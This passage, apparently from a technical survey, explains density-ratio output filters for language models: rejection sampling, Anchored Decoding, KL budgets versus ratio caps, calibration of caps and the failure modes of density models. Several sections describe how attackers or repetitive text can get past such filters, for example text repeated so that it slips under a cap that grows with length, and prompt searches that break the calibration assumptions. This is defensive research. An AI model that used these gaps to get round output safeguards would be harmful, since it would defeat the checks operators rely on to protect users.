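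Lipkin and colleagues give a more natural example. If no word may be longer than five letters, a model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then it has no good way to continue.

The remedy is to record the total probability Z that the generator gives to the allowed tokens at each step, and to weight the text by the product of these values. In the two-opening example, texts beginning with A get a weight of 0.01 and those beginning with B get 0.99. Choosing among many generated texts in proportion to their weights restores the correct shares of 1% and 99%.

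Computing Z exactly means testing every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and some tests are slow. Lipkin and colleagues' method, adaptive weighted rejection sampling, tests only the tokens it draws:

1. Draw a token and test it. If it fails, remove it from the list and draw again, until one passes. This is the token to use.
2. Continue in the same way, without restoring the removed tokens, until a token passes for the second time.
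3. Estimate Z as (1 − r)/(n + 1), where r is the total probability of the tokens that failed in step 1 and n is the number of failures in both steps.

The estimate is right on average. For example, suppose there are only two tokens, an allowed one with probability 0.2 and a forbidden one with probability 0.8. The estimate is 1 if the allowed token comes up twice in a row (probability 0.04), 0.5 if the forbidden one comes up only in step 2 (0.16), and 0.1 if it comes up in step 1 (0.8). The average is 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.2, which is the true Z.

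Sequential Monte Carlo uses these weights as it extends many partial texts in parallel, occasionally discarding those with low weights and copying those with high ones. This removes failing texts before they use much computation, whereas whole-text rejection generates every text to the end. Lipkin and colleagues report better accuracy and shorter running times than existing methods on five tasks, including database queries and molecule design.

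A density model can supply the weights too. Each token's weight is its probability under d divided by its probability under g, so a partial text's weight is its density ratio so far. For targets that depend on the finished text, Zhao and colleagues train an extra function to estimate how well each partial text is likely to turn out.

With this method, a text picked from a finite batch follows the target only approximately, although the average of the weights is correct for any number of partial texts. If the generator is a poor match for the target, a few texts may carry nearly all the weight. The method therefore has no equivalent of the ceiling T d(y)/M, which holds for every text however poor the generator is.

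### A divergence budget for each token

Another approach blends the two models' next-token probabilities, which removes the need for rejection. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses this to stop a large model from reproducing copyrighted books. The generator is Llama 3.1 70B, which can recite passages from popular novels. The density model is TinyComma 1.8B, a small model trained only on openly licensed and public-domain text.

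At each step, the method finds the next-token distribution closest to the generator's whose KL divergence from the density model's is no more than a budget kₜ. The solution is a weighted geometric mean,

output ∝ d^w × g^(1−w),

with the weight w between 0 and 1. If the generator is already within the budget, w is 0 and the output is the generator's. If the budget is zero, w is 1 and the output is the density model's. In between, a short numerical search finds the w that uses up the budget exactly.

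The operator sets an allowance of k nats per token, and unspent allowance carries over. The budget for token t is

kₜ = max(0, t × k − nats spent so far − prompt debt).

With k = 1.5, no debt and ten easy tokens that used 0.2 nats each, the eleventh token has a budget of 16.5 − 2 = 14.5 nats. This lets the generator supply an occasional name or fact to which the small model gives a very low probability. But reciting a memorised passage uses up the budget, because the small model gives a low probability to one token after another.

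The debt tightens the budget when the prompt looks memorised. To compute it, He and colleagues take the five prompt tokens with the highest ratio of large-model to small-model probability and average the logs of those ratios. They found that copying usually starts early in a continuation, and the debt keeps the probabilities of the first few tokens close to the small model's.

The tests used excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and prompts for short biographies. The table gives some results for 200-token outputs. Fluency is another model's rating from 1 to 5.

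| Setting | Average longest copied run (words) | Fluency | Biographical claims supported by web searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma alone | 1.7 | 3.0 | 9% |
| k = 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 24% |
| k = 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 48% |
| k = 5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 53% |
| k = 15 | 9.9 | 4.0 | 54% |
| Llama alone | 10.7 | 4.0 | 52% |

He and colleagues report that, across six pairs of models, the method closes up to 75% of the gap in copying between the large model and the small one. Their detailed figures for this pair are somewhat better. At k = 5, the method closes about 80% of the gap, averaged over six measures of copying, with no loss of accuracy and almost no loss of fluency. Generation takes only 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone, because the second model is small. In each of the other five pairs, the two models split text into different tokens, so the method has to work byte by byte. In their test,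 that took 1.5 times as long, with a wait of over three seconds before the first byte.

A tight budget suppresses facts as well as copied prose. Asked for a biography of the South Korean singer IU, the method produced one at k = 0.5 that described her as an American born in Los Angeles. At k = 1, the biography gave her birthplace as Seoul. A large gap between the models' probabilities can mean that the generator has memorised a passage or that it has learned more than the second model, and the density ratio doesn't distinguish the two.

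### Why a KL budget is weaker than a cap

Anchored Decoding guarantees that the KL divergence of the whole output from the density model is at most K, the sum of the allowances. For 200 tokens at k = 1.5, K is 300 nats, which is too large to rule out copying. A 100-token passage whose tokens each have a probability of 0.05 under the density model has a total probability of about e⁻³⁰⁰, so a system that recited it every time would have a KL divergence of 300 nats and satisfy the guarantee. The low rate of copying in the experiments is good evidence that the method works on those books, but it doesn't follow from the bound.

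Even a small KL budget says little about rare events, because it limits an average. Suppose the density model gives some harmful event a probability of one in a million. If the output has probability p of producing the event, its KL divergence from d is at least

p log(p/10⁻⁶) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − 10⁻⁶)).

If the average log ratio is limited to 5 nats, p can be as high as 0.41. Each harmful output then has a log ratio of about 13 nats, but harmful outputs come up only 41% of the time, and the harmless ones bring the average down to 5. A cap on the ratio applies to each text separately, so harmless outputs can't offset harmful ones. If no text may be more than e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as under d, p is at most 0.00015.

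| Probability of the event under d | Highest probability with a KL budget of 5 nats | Highest probability with a ratio cap of e⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| One in a million | 0.41 | 0.00015 |
| One in a billion | 0.27 | 0.00000015 |

A better density model that makes the harmful event a thousand times rarer improves the cap's limit a thousandfold but barely changes the KL budget's limit.

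He and colleagues also built a version of their method with a ratio cap. Its next-token distribution is min(s × g, e^kₜ × d), where s makes the probabilities sum to 1. This has the same form as the smooth filter's output, applied to one token at a time. In their tests, it gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency than the KL version, but a worse one for factual accuracy. They prefer the KL version for copyright because, they argue, courts look for substantial similarity and not for a single high-probability token. The cap is more suitable for a dangerous dose, where one bad output matters.

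But a cap on each token is restrictive over a long text. To keep a 200-token text within e⁵ overall, an even split leaves 0.025 nats per token, so no token can be more than 2.5% more probable than under d. In the two-word example, this lowers the probability of the generator's more probable word from 65% to 51%, almost the density model's 50%. A KL budget of 5 nats, split evenly, would allow 61%. A whole-text filter with the same overall ceiling of e⁵ keeps the word at about 59%, because it can let some texts use much more of the cap than others. This filter takes about nine draws per text.

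## How can M be chosen when the largest ratio is unknown?

Computing the density ratio of one text takes a single pass through each model. Finding the largest ratio of any text is much harder, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 200 tokens. Multiplying the largest possible ratios at each position gives a valid M, but one too large to be useful. If a token at each position can be up to 1,000 times as probable under the density model as under the generator, this M is 10⁶⁰⁰ for 200 tokens. If texts can be any length, there may be no largest ratio.

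The probability that the filter returns y within T tries is at most T d(y)/M for every M, even one smaller than the largest ratio. But if M is too small, the output no longer follows d exactly, and the operator doesn't know how far off it is. The operator can choose M from a sample of ratios, or from something already known, which may be an acceptable error, a compute budget or a tolerable amount of harm.

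### Taking the largest ratio in a sample

In *Empirical supremum rejection sampling*, Caffo, Booth and Davison (2002) use ordinary rejection sampling with a running estimate of M. The estimate can start at 1, the lowest value M could have. The sampler tests each draw against the current estimate and raises the estimate to the draw's ratio if that ratio is larger.

For discrete outputs such as texts, this sampler provably differs from an exact one only finitely many times, however long it runs. The estimate of M becomes exact, and stays exact, once the generator produces the text y* with the largest ratio, which takes 1/g(y*) draws on average. The proof assumes that some text attains the largest ratio and that the generator can produce every text that d allows.

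The wait rules this out for long texts, because the generator produces the text with the largest ratio far less often than the second model would. In the two-word example, that text is the generator's less favoured word repeated 200 times, which the generator produces with probability 0.35²⁰⁰. It takes about 10⁹¹ draws on average to appear, compared with 10³¹ draws for exact sampling with the right M.

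The method works much better on small problems. Caffo and colleagues tested it on drawing a single number from a statistical model. With a good generator (acceptance rate above 85%), the sampler got 3% of its first ten decisions wrong on average. With a poor one (acceptance rate of 2%), it got 33% of the first ten and 7% of the first hundred wrong.

They reduce these errors by setting M above the largest ratio seen so far. For 95% confidence, their formula sets log M to the largest log ratio plus about 9.3 times the gap between the two largest. With the poor generator, this lowered the share of wrongly accepted draws in the first hundred from 7% to 1%. But the formula relies on the log ratio rising smoothly to a single peak, so that the top few values indicate how far away the peak is. The ratio doesn't vary smoothly across texts, and changing one word can change it a thousandfold.

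Caffo and colleagues also warn that the method suits long runs of samples from one target, not single draws. A chatbot mostly needs single draws. Each new prompt changes g and the largest ratio, so the estimate has to start again for every reply.

### Accepting a stated error

For quasi-rejection sampling, Eikema and colleagues bound the error at any M:

total variation distance from d ≤ the probability, under d, of texts whose ratio exceeds M.

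A text y whose ratio is at most M has output probability d(y)/(M A(M)), which is at least d(y) because M A(M) is never more than 1. So only texts with ratios above M can have an output probability below d(y). The total variation distance is the sum of these shortfalls, each of which is at most d(y).

The bound falls to zero as M grows, provided the generator can produce every text that has nonzero probability under d. If the generator's sampling settings rule out texts that make up 10% of d's probability, the error never drops below 0.1.

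In the four-output example with M = 1, outputs 2 and 3 have ratios above M and a combined probability of 0.599 under d, so the bound of Eikema and colleagues is 0.599, far above the true distance of 0.070. The earlier bound, 1 − M × A(M), was 0.149. It is never looser than theirs, because it includes only the part of each text's probability d(y) above M g(y), whereas theirs includes all of d(y) when the ratio is above M.

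The first test by Eikema and colleagues shows that a ratio with no upper limit can be harmless. Both d and g are Poisson distributions, which describe random counts, with averages of 11 and 10. The ratio for a count of x is e⁻¹ × 1.1ˣ, which grows without limit, so exact rejection sampling is impossible. At M = 4, however, only counts of 26 or more have ratios above M, and their total probability under d is about 0.00008. Using ten million draws, Eikema and colleagues estimated an error below 0.0001 at an acceptance rate of 0.25.

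Accepting a small error also greatly reduces the number of draws in the two-word example. With M at 21 million, only about 4% of d's probability belongs to texts with larger ratios, and a 200-token text takes roughly 21 million draws instead of 10³¹. That is still far too many for a chatbot, but nearly all the extra draws in exact sampling are due to texts that hardly ever occur.

### How many draws does an approximate sample need?

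If the operator knows only the KL divergence between the models, the number of draws that guarantees a small error can be enormous. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, consider someone who has n draws from the generator and must pick one of them, so that the pick's distribution is within a total variation distance ε of d. They prove that it is enough to have

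n ≥ (2/(1 − ε)) × log(2/ε) × e^(4 KL(d‖g)/ε).

For an error of 0.1, this is about 360 draws if the KL divergence is 0.1 nats and more than 10¹⁸ if it is 1 nat. The divergence is in the exponent because it limits only the average log ratio, so a fraction ε of d's probability can belong to texts with log ratios around KL(d‖g)/ε. The sampler has to reach most of these texts.

Other measures of the gap give far smaller numbers of draws. The chi-squared divergence is the average density ratio under d, minus 1, so it gives large ratios much more weight. The number of draws therefore grows only in proportion to the divergence divided by ε. With a chi-squared divergence of 1 and an error ε of 0.1, about 140 draws are enough.

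Block and Polyanskiy also prove that, for any given divergence, some pairs of distributions need close to this many draws, whatever method is used to pick among them. Other pairs can need far fewer. In the two-word example, the KL formula gives more than 10⁴⁰⁰ draws to get within 0.04 of d, but about a hundred million are more than enough. A single divergence is therefore a poor guide to M, and the operator needs to know how the ratios are distributed.

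### Estimating the error from the generator's own draws

Eikema and colleagues estimate that distribution from a sample. A text appears among the generator's draws with frequency g(y), so weighting each draw by its ratio, r(y) = d(y)/g(y), restores its frequency under d. This is importance sampling. With n draws, the estimates are

- acceptance rate: the average of min(1, r(y)/M)
- error bound: the sum of r(y) over the draws with r(y) > M, divided by n

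One sample gives both numbers for every M, so the operator can plot error against acceptance rate and pick a point on the curve.

They did this for GPT-2, a 2019 model, using a million draws for each generator. For texts containing "Wikileaks", using GPT-2 itself as the generator gives exact samples, but only about one draw in 10,000 is accepted. Prompting it with a line such as "Here is what I know about Wikileaks:" raised the acceptance rate but introduced some error, which varied a lot between prompts. A generator trained with distributional policy gradient gave the best curve, reaching a very low error at a higher acceptance rate than GPT-2 on its own.

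A second target was a set of short biographies, all about scientists and half about women. A version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies rarely wrote about scientists or women, and a generator trained for the target only partly met the two conditions.

| Sampler | About scientists | About women |
|---|---|---|
| Biography model | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Trained generator, no filter | 69.0% | 27.3% |
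| Filter accepting 1 draw in 10 | 99.7% | 44.8% |
| Filter accepting 1 draw in 1,000 | 99.8% | 49.5% |

Ten draws per text give most of the visible improvement. The estimated total variation distance is still 0.27 at that point, so the output differs from the target in ways that these two percentages don't measure.

The estimates are less convincing at very low acceptance rates. In a third experiment, the filter chose paraphrases of three sentences from candidates made by machine-translating each sentence into German and back. At one acceptance per 100,000 draws, the estimated distances were 0.20, 0.42 and nearly 0. A million draws at that rate contain only about ten acceptances, so these estimates depend on very few texts.

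### Fixing the compute budget

If an operator knows only that the filter can make, say, ten draws per text on average, M has to be set so that one draw in ten is accepted.

Eikema and colleagues choose M using the draws themselves. The filter accepts a text y when the random number u is at most r(y)/M, so r(y)/u is the largest M at which that draw would be accepted. The algorithm stores this number for every draw and sets M so that one tenth of the stored numbers lie above it. As more draws arrive, it updates M and discards any provisionally accepted text that no longer passes. It never raises M above the largest ratio observed so far, because that would only add rejections.

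Verine and colleagues prove that no other rule gets closer to d on the same budget. They also prove a minimum for how much a budget of K draws per text improves the output. If the largest ratio is R, the filter reduces every f-divergence from d by at least a fraction (K − 1)/R. This guarantee is very weak for language models, at about 0.01% when R is a million and K is 100. For KL divergence, the guaranteed fraction is log K/log R, which is one third in the same case. Both formulas require R to be finite, and the operator needs to know R to calculate the guarantee but not to run the filter.

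Their experiments used a diffusion model that generates small pictures. A standard measure of the distance from real pictures (lower is better) fell from 1.97 without a filter to 1.58 at two draws per picture and 1.57 at four. Going from two draws to four barely helped, perhaps because a neural network had to estimate the ratios and its errors limited the improvement. A text filter doesn't have that problem because it can compute the ratios directly from the two language models' probabilities.

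### When the sample misses the text that matters

All these estimates come from the generator's draws, and the texts that cause the error are the ones it hardly ever draws.

Suppose one text has g = 0.00001 and d = 0.2, a ratio of 20,000, and the two models agree on the relative probabilities of all other texts. Every other text then has a ratio of 0.8. A sample of 1,000 draws from g misses the unusual text 99% of the time. When it does, the largest ratio in the sample is 0.8, and the estimated error bound at M = 1 is zero. But the filter returns the unusual text about once in 80,000 outputs, whereas d would produce it one time in five, so the true error is almost exactly 0.2.

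In the remaining 1% of cases, the text turns up, usually once, with a weight of 20,000. Dividing by 1,000 draws gives an estimated probability of 20, even though a probability can't exceed 1. The estimate is correct on average, because 20 times 1% is 0.2, but no single sample of this size gives an answer near 0.2. Reducing the chance of missing the text to 5% would take 300,000 draws, and ten times as many if the text were ten times rarer.

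Eikema and colleagues checked their estimates by running the filter and comparing the percentages of scientists, women and so on in 50,000 accepted texts with the percentages they had predicted. The close match is good evidence that the calculation is right, but this check can't detect a missing text, because the estimates and the accepted texts came from the same generator.

Two other checks can reveal missing text. The first is to average the ratio over the generator's draws. If d is a language model whose probabilities sum to 1, the true average is 1, because the sum of g(y) × d(y)/g(y) is the sum of d(y). In the example, the sample average is 0.8, and the shortfall of 0.2 is the probability d gives the missing text. In the two-word example, 1,000 draws typically give an average near 0.1, a clear sign that the sample has missed most of d. This check doesn't work if d is a score with an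 unknown total, like the "Wikileaks" and biography targets, because the average ratio is then the only estimate of that total.

The second check is to draw from the density model, if that is possible. One in five of its draws is the text with the ratio of 20,000, so 20 draws include it about 99% of the time. The average of max(0, 1 − M/r(y)) over draws from this model estimates 1 − M × A(M), the tighter of the two error bounds. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so no rare text can dominate the average, and 1,000 draws estimate the bound to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. An operator could do this with the medical density model, since it is a language model and can be sampled. The operator would still need draws from the generator to estimate the acceptance rate, but no rare text can dominate that average either, because min(1, r(y)/M) also lies between 0 and 1.

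### Fixing the tolerated harm

The operator of the medical chatbot wants to know how far to trust the generator before harmful answers become too common, and isn't trying to imitate d. Prinster and colleagues choose the cap c = 1/M to answer that question. In their method, conformal policy control, d is the trusted safe model and g is the newer one. The operator sets a tolerated average loss α, where the loss could be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The method also needs calibration data, which are answers from the safe model that someone has labelled with their losses.

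The calibration goes as follows:

1. Start with a very small c, at which the filter's output is almost the safe model's, and estimate A(M) from fresh draws.
2. Weight each labelled answer by its probability in the filter's output divided by its probability under the safe model.
3. Add one imaginary answer with the worst possible loss and the largest weight that any answer could have.
4. Compute the weighted average loss. If it is at most α, raise c and repeat from step 2. At the first c that fails, stop and use the previous one.

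The search starts with small, cautious values of c and moves to larger ones because harm doesn't always rise steadily with c. A larger c might pass the test by luck after a smaller one has failed.

The imaginary reply stands in for the next output, whose loss is still unknown, and it keeps c low when there are few labels. In the four-output example, an operator who tolerates 2% harmful replies and knows all the probabilities could set c at about 19. If the operator has 200 labelled replies from the safe model instead of the probabilities, there is an 82% chance that none of them is harmful, because the safe model gives the harmful reply once in a thousand times. With no harmful labels, the imaginary reply accounts for all of the estimated loss and limits c to about 3.9.

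These weights are easier to bound than those in quasi-rejection sampling, where a weight is d(y)/g(y) and has no useful limit. By the density ceiling, no weight here can exceed c/A(M) as long as all the labelled answers come from the safe model, so an unseen text can't have a weight of 20,000 unless the operator allows a cap that high. Prinster and colleagues instead estimate the largest weight from a sample of texts. Their estimate can be too low in later rounds, when the labelled answers come from a mixture of earlier models, and c could then be too high.

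If B is the worst possible loss, the guarantee is

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε is the expected relative change in c when one labelled answer is replaced by another. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the expected loss is at most 0.24. Capping the ratio helps here, because raising c by 1% changes no text's output probability by more than about 1%. A stable c therefore gives a stable output.

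The theorem requires the safe model's average loss to be at most α and the weighted loss to pass the test at the smallest c. Each model must also give positive probability to every text that the others can produce. Common sampling settings violate this condition, but mixing a small share of the safe model into the new one restores it. Finally, the theorem assumes exact weights. Computing them would require summing over every possible order of the data, so the practical algorithm approximates them, and the guarantee doesn't strictly cover that algorithm.

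A more serious limitation for a chatbot is that the guarantee holds only on average over prompts, and only if future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. A user who searches for a prompt that makes the generator produce unwanted outputs breaks this assumption. The bound T d(y)/M still applies to that user if the density model ignores the prompt, so an operator can use calibration to choose c for ordinary users and then check what the resulting bound allows an attacker.

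Prinster and colleagues ran four experiments, and the one closest to a medical chatbot didn't use the ratio cap.

| Task | Ratio cap | Tolerated rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing doubtful claims from medical answers | No | 0.5% to 10% false claims | At or below the tolerated rate |
| Choosing training examples from three datasets | Yes | 20% infeasible choices | Rate controlled while prediction error fell |
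| Designing sequences with a language model | Yes | Several, some above 60% | Rate controlled; over 80% infeasible without the cap |
| Optimising a function of two variables | Yes | 40% infeasible choices | Well below 40%; above 40% without the cap |

In the medical task, GPT-3.5-Turbo had written the answers, and the method removed individual claims whose confidence score was below a threshold, without using a second model's probabilities. It used a related theorem to choose the threshold and kept at least as many true claims as two older methods did.

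Only the sequence task applied the cap to a language model, and that model was small, with 14 million parameters. It wrote strings of 32 symbols in a task that imitates the design of biological molecules and forbids some pairs of neighbouring symbols. Over 20 rounds of training for higher scores, the model broke this rule more and more often. A cap that tolerated rule-breaking in somewhat more than 60% of strings gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on invalid strings.

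The evidence for calibrating a ratio cap comes from settings where failures are common and a tolerated failure rate of 20% or more is reasonable. Calibration takes far more data when harms are rare. With c = 10 and a tolerated rate of one harmful answer in a thousand, an operator needs about 10,000 labelled answers from the safe model, even if all of them are harmless.

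## What happens when the density model is wrong?

A well-chosen M brings the filter's output close to the density model, d. The operator of the medical chatbot wants it close to the intended target, q, which is the distribution of sensible medical answers. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct route from the output to q is never longer than the route through d:

distance(output, q) ≤ distance(output, d) + distance(d, q).

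The truncation error is the distance from the output to d, and it comes from capping acceptance probabilities at 1. The model error is the distance from d to q. Raising M shrinks the truncation error to zero but doesn't change the model error.

Suppose an operator in the four-output example wants the generator's answers without the harmful one, so q is 52.6%, 31.6%, 15.8% and 0%. The model error is 0.126, so exact sampling at M = 4/3 gives an output distribution that is 0.126 from q. At M = 0.8, the output distribution is 0.126 from d but only 0.001 from q. Raising M can therefore make the output worse if the generator is better than the density model on harmless texts.

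No diagnostic that uses only g and d can detect error in the density model. The acceptance rate, the average ratio and the estimates of truncation error would all stay the same if q were different. Zhao and colleagues bound the KL divergence between a sampler's output and its stated target in both directions, but this filter's stated target is d, so the bounds don't measure how far d is from q.

Chen, Huang and colleagues point out in *The Coverage Principle* (2025) that KL(q‖d) can't be estimated in general, because it depends on the unknown probabilities q(y). An operator with a sample of approved medical answers can measure the cross-entropy, the average of −log d(y) over those answers. Cross-entropy equals KL(q‖d) plus an unknown constant that depends only on q, so it can rank two density models but doesn't show how far the better one is from q.

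### Small errors per token add up

If d differs from q by only 0.01 nats per token, the divergence over 200 tokens is 2 nats. Pinsker's inequality, the usual way to turn KL divergence into a limit on total variation distance, then gives

distance(d, q) ≤ √(KL(q‖d)/2) = √(2/2) = 1,

which is true of any two distributions.

The true distance can be smaller. Suppose q assigns probabilities of 57% and 43% to two equally good words at every position, while d gives each 50%. The gap is about 0.01 nats per token, and over 200 tokens the total variation distance is about 0.68. Few readers would notice the difference, so total variation may be too strict a measure here.

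Chen, Huang and colleagues study the coverage profile, which is the share of good texts that the model underrates by a factor of N or more. This measure matters more to a filter, because a filter is likely to reject good texts that d badly underrates. With a KL divergence of 2 nats, their general bound allows the model to underrate up to 34% of good texts by a factor of 1,000 or more. In the example with two words, the actual share is about 0.6%.

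They also prove that ordinary language-model training controls this share better than the KL divergence suggests. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the text, but the coverage profile didn't. Their main theorem assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces q exactly.

A small density model probably can't match q. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, analyse training when no available model matches q. They construct cases in which one available model is close to q, but training picks another whose error grows with the length of the text. Every training objective that sums a loss over tokens has this problem in the worst case. One of their examples of a mismatch is training a weak model to imitate a powerful one, which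 is how Emde and colleagues finished training their medical density model. The theorem doesn't show that the medical model has large errors, but good average performance on single tokens is weak evidence against them.

### Why likelihood training suits a filter badly

Training maximises the average log probability that d gives to good texts. Bad texts are not included in that average, so giving them probability lowers it only by leaving less for the good texts.

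Suppose a density model moves 1% of its total probability onto junk. Every good text keeps 99% of its former probability, so the loss rises by −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per text. A 200-token answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 1 in 20 has a loss of about 600 nats, so the change is one part in 60,000. Underrating good texts costs more:

| Fault in the density model | Extra loss, in nats per text |
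|---|---|
| 1% of its probability is on junk | 0.01 |
| 10% of its probability is on junk | 0.11 |
| 99% of its probability is on junk | 4.6 |
| It underrates 1% of good texts by a factor of 1,000 | 0.06 |
| It underrates 1% of good texts by a factor of a million | 0.13 |
| It gives 1% of good texts zero probability | Infinite |

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) shows that a model can have an excellent likelihood and still produce terrible samples. Its example is a model that outputs junk 99% of the time and samples from a good model the rest of the time. The junk lowers the log-likelihood by at most 4.6 nats, which was negligible because the image models of the time differed by thousands of nats.

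For a safety filter, the junk matters much more. If all of the 1% falls on the harmful reply in the four-output example, d gives that reply a probability of 0.011 instead of 0.001. With five tries and M = 0.1, the limit on how often an attacker can get the harmful reply rises from 0.05 to 0.55. An operator who checked d only on approved answers would see almost no change.

The harm from a wrong density model depends on which bad answers it makes too probable. A model trained only on medical text probably gives most of its misplaced probability to garbled medicine, and very little to tax fraud. Emde and colleagues found that the gap in log probability between medical and other answers widened as the answers got longer. Dangerous medical answers are harder to filter out because they can differ from good ones by a single token. If the density model gives "500" a probability of 0.3 in a sentence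 about a dose and "5,000" a probability of 0.01, the wrong dose makes the whole answer only 30 times less probable. A cap loose enough to pass ordinary long answers will often let that answer through. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that their density model probably can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings.

The density model can also underrate good texts that are rare. Chen, Huang and colleagues give a simple example, an event with a small probability p. In a sample of 1/p observations, the event is absent about 37% of the time, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of its probability is then zero. So if one good answer in 200,000 is about a particular disease, a training set of 200,000 answers has about a 37% chance of not mentioning it. A neural network can generalise from related diseases and never gives a text a probability of exactly zero, but it may still badly underrate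 the answer.

Low probability is a common proxy for rarity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses it to measure how unusual a statement is, after checking the proxy on OLMo, a family of models with public training data. However, a high score from d does not prove that the training set contained the text. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025), only 40% of the six-token sequences to which a model assigned high probability had an exact match in its training data.

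### Faults that both models share

The filter depends on g(y)/d(y), so an error that multiplies both probabilities by the same factor cancels. If both models assign a text a million times too much probability, its ratio still looks normal and the filter accepts it.

In a collection of newsgroup posts, Emde and colleagues found meaningless entries that repeated a phrase such as "Nanaimo British Columbia". These entries had the highest probabilities of any text under both the generator and the density model. The researchers reported the 99.99th percentile as the largest probability in this collection instead of the true maximum, so their worst case excludes the most extreme texts. They argue, reasonably, that nobody would attack a chatbot to obtain such strings.

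Language models assign too much probability to repeated text because each copy makes the next more predictable. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) tested this by feeding a model the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" repeatedly. The probabilities of its tokens rose quickly and levelled off near 1. A ten-token sentence with a probability of 0.1 per token has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. If every token in the later copies has a probability of 0.99, twenty copies together have a probability of about 10⁻¹¹, compared with 10⁻²⁰⁰ for an ordinary text of the same length at 0.1 per token.

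Repetition can also get text past a cap that grows with length. Suppose the cap allows a factor of 40 per token, and a ten-token sentence is 100 times as probable per token under g as under d. Its ratio is 10²⁰ and the cap is about 10¹⁶, so the hard rule rejects it. If the generator writes the sentence five times and both models give the later copies a probability near 1, the ratio stays near 10²⁰. The cap for 50 tokens is about 10⁸⁰, so the filter accepts the text.

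Generators do produce such loops, though rarely. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, in the programming tool Cursor. Whether a different density model would avoid the fault depends on what causes it. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two possible causes, repetitive training text and the way trained networks copy from their context. Cleaner training data for d would help if the training text is the cause, but if copying is, any density model of the same type could have the fault.

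A separate test for repetition is a simpler remedy. Extra rejections can't raise the probability that a try returns a given text y, so the limit T d(y)/M still holds. This is also true of any other test that only rejects, such as a check on doses.

Bland prose also gets high probabilities. Studies usually report this as perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log probability per token, so lower perplexity means more predictable text. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three AI systems rewrite personal narratives and scored the results with GPT-2. Perplexity fell from 22.8 to 17.7 for GPT-5.4, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Over 200 tokens, the drop for GPT-5.4 makes a rewrite about 10²² times as probable as an equally long original, so a ceiling proportional to GPT-2's probability would be 10²² times higher for the rewrite.

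In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), a version of Mistral-7B that rewrote AI text to sound human had a perplexity of 9.0 under GPT-2, compared with 23.7 for human text. Its output was much too predictable to be typical human writing, but a rule that only rewarded high probability would have scored it above the human text. Some of the gap may come from differences in register and sentence structure.

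### How well do likelihoods and ratios separate wanted from unwanted text?

Researchers have tested both scores for detecting text from outside a model's intended domain. They usually report the AUROC, the chance that a random unwanted text gets a more suspicious score than a random wanted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the wanted text usually gets the more suspicious score.

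The first warnings about likelihood came from image models. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2018 finding that models trained on one set of images could give higher probabilities to a completely different set. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) shows that likelihood works well for detecting out-of-distribution images when the density model is trained on features extracted by a trained network instead of raw pixels.

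Zhang and colleagues found an even more extreme failure in text. They fine-tuned a language model on wanted text and compared two scores. One was the likelihood under the fine-tuned model, and the other was the ratio of the original model's probability to the fine-tuned model's. This ratio is g/d if the original model is the generator and the fine-tuned one is the density model. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, from 2023.

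| Wanted text | Unwanted text | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film-review extracts | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Five kinds of assistant request | Two other kinds | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| 150 kinds of assistant request | Requests of no supported kind | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
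| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The likelihood of 0.008 is mostly due to length. Newsgroup posts are much longer than the film-review extracts, and longer texts have lower probabilities whatever their subject. Dividing by the other model's probability removes most of this effect.

The ratio did worse than likelihood on text-message spam. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both models assign low probability to the deliberate misspellings, so the original model represents spam poorly. When they fine-tuned the original model on spam, the AUROC rose to 1.000. A density-model filter can't replace g in its ratio with a spam-trained model, because its guarantees require the real generator's probabilities, but it could use the spam-trained ratio as an additional test.

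The experiments on chatbots gave less consistent results. The models were fine-tuned for mathematics or law, and the unwanted texts were answers to general questions. When the ratio used the probabilities of the answer alone, AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 for the mathematics model and from 0.89 to 0.99 for the law model. Conditioning both probabilities on the question raised the mathematics scores to between 0.74 and 0.99 but lowered the law scores to between 0.005 and 0.39. An operator would need to test the chosen form of the ratio on the exact pair of models.

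Emde and colleagues' medical filter rejected 99% of general-knowledge answers and only 1% of medical ones at the threshold that best separated the two groups. This is strong evidence that the filter can block answers on unrelated subjects. It is much weaker evidence that the filter can block bad medical advice, because the researchers had removed medical topics and ambiguous answers from the general-knowledge set.

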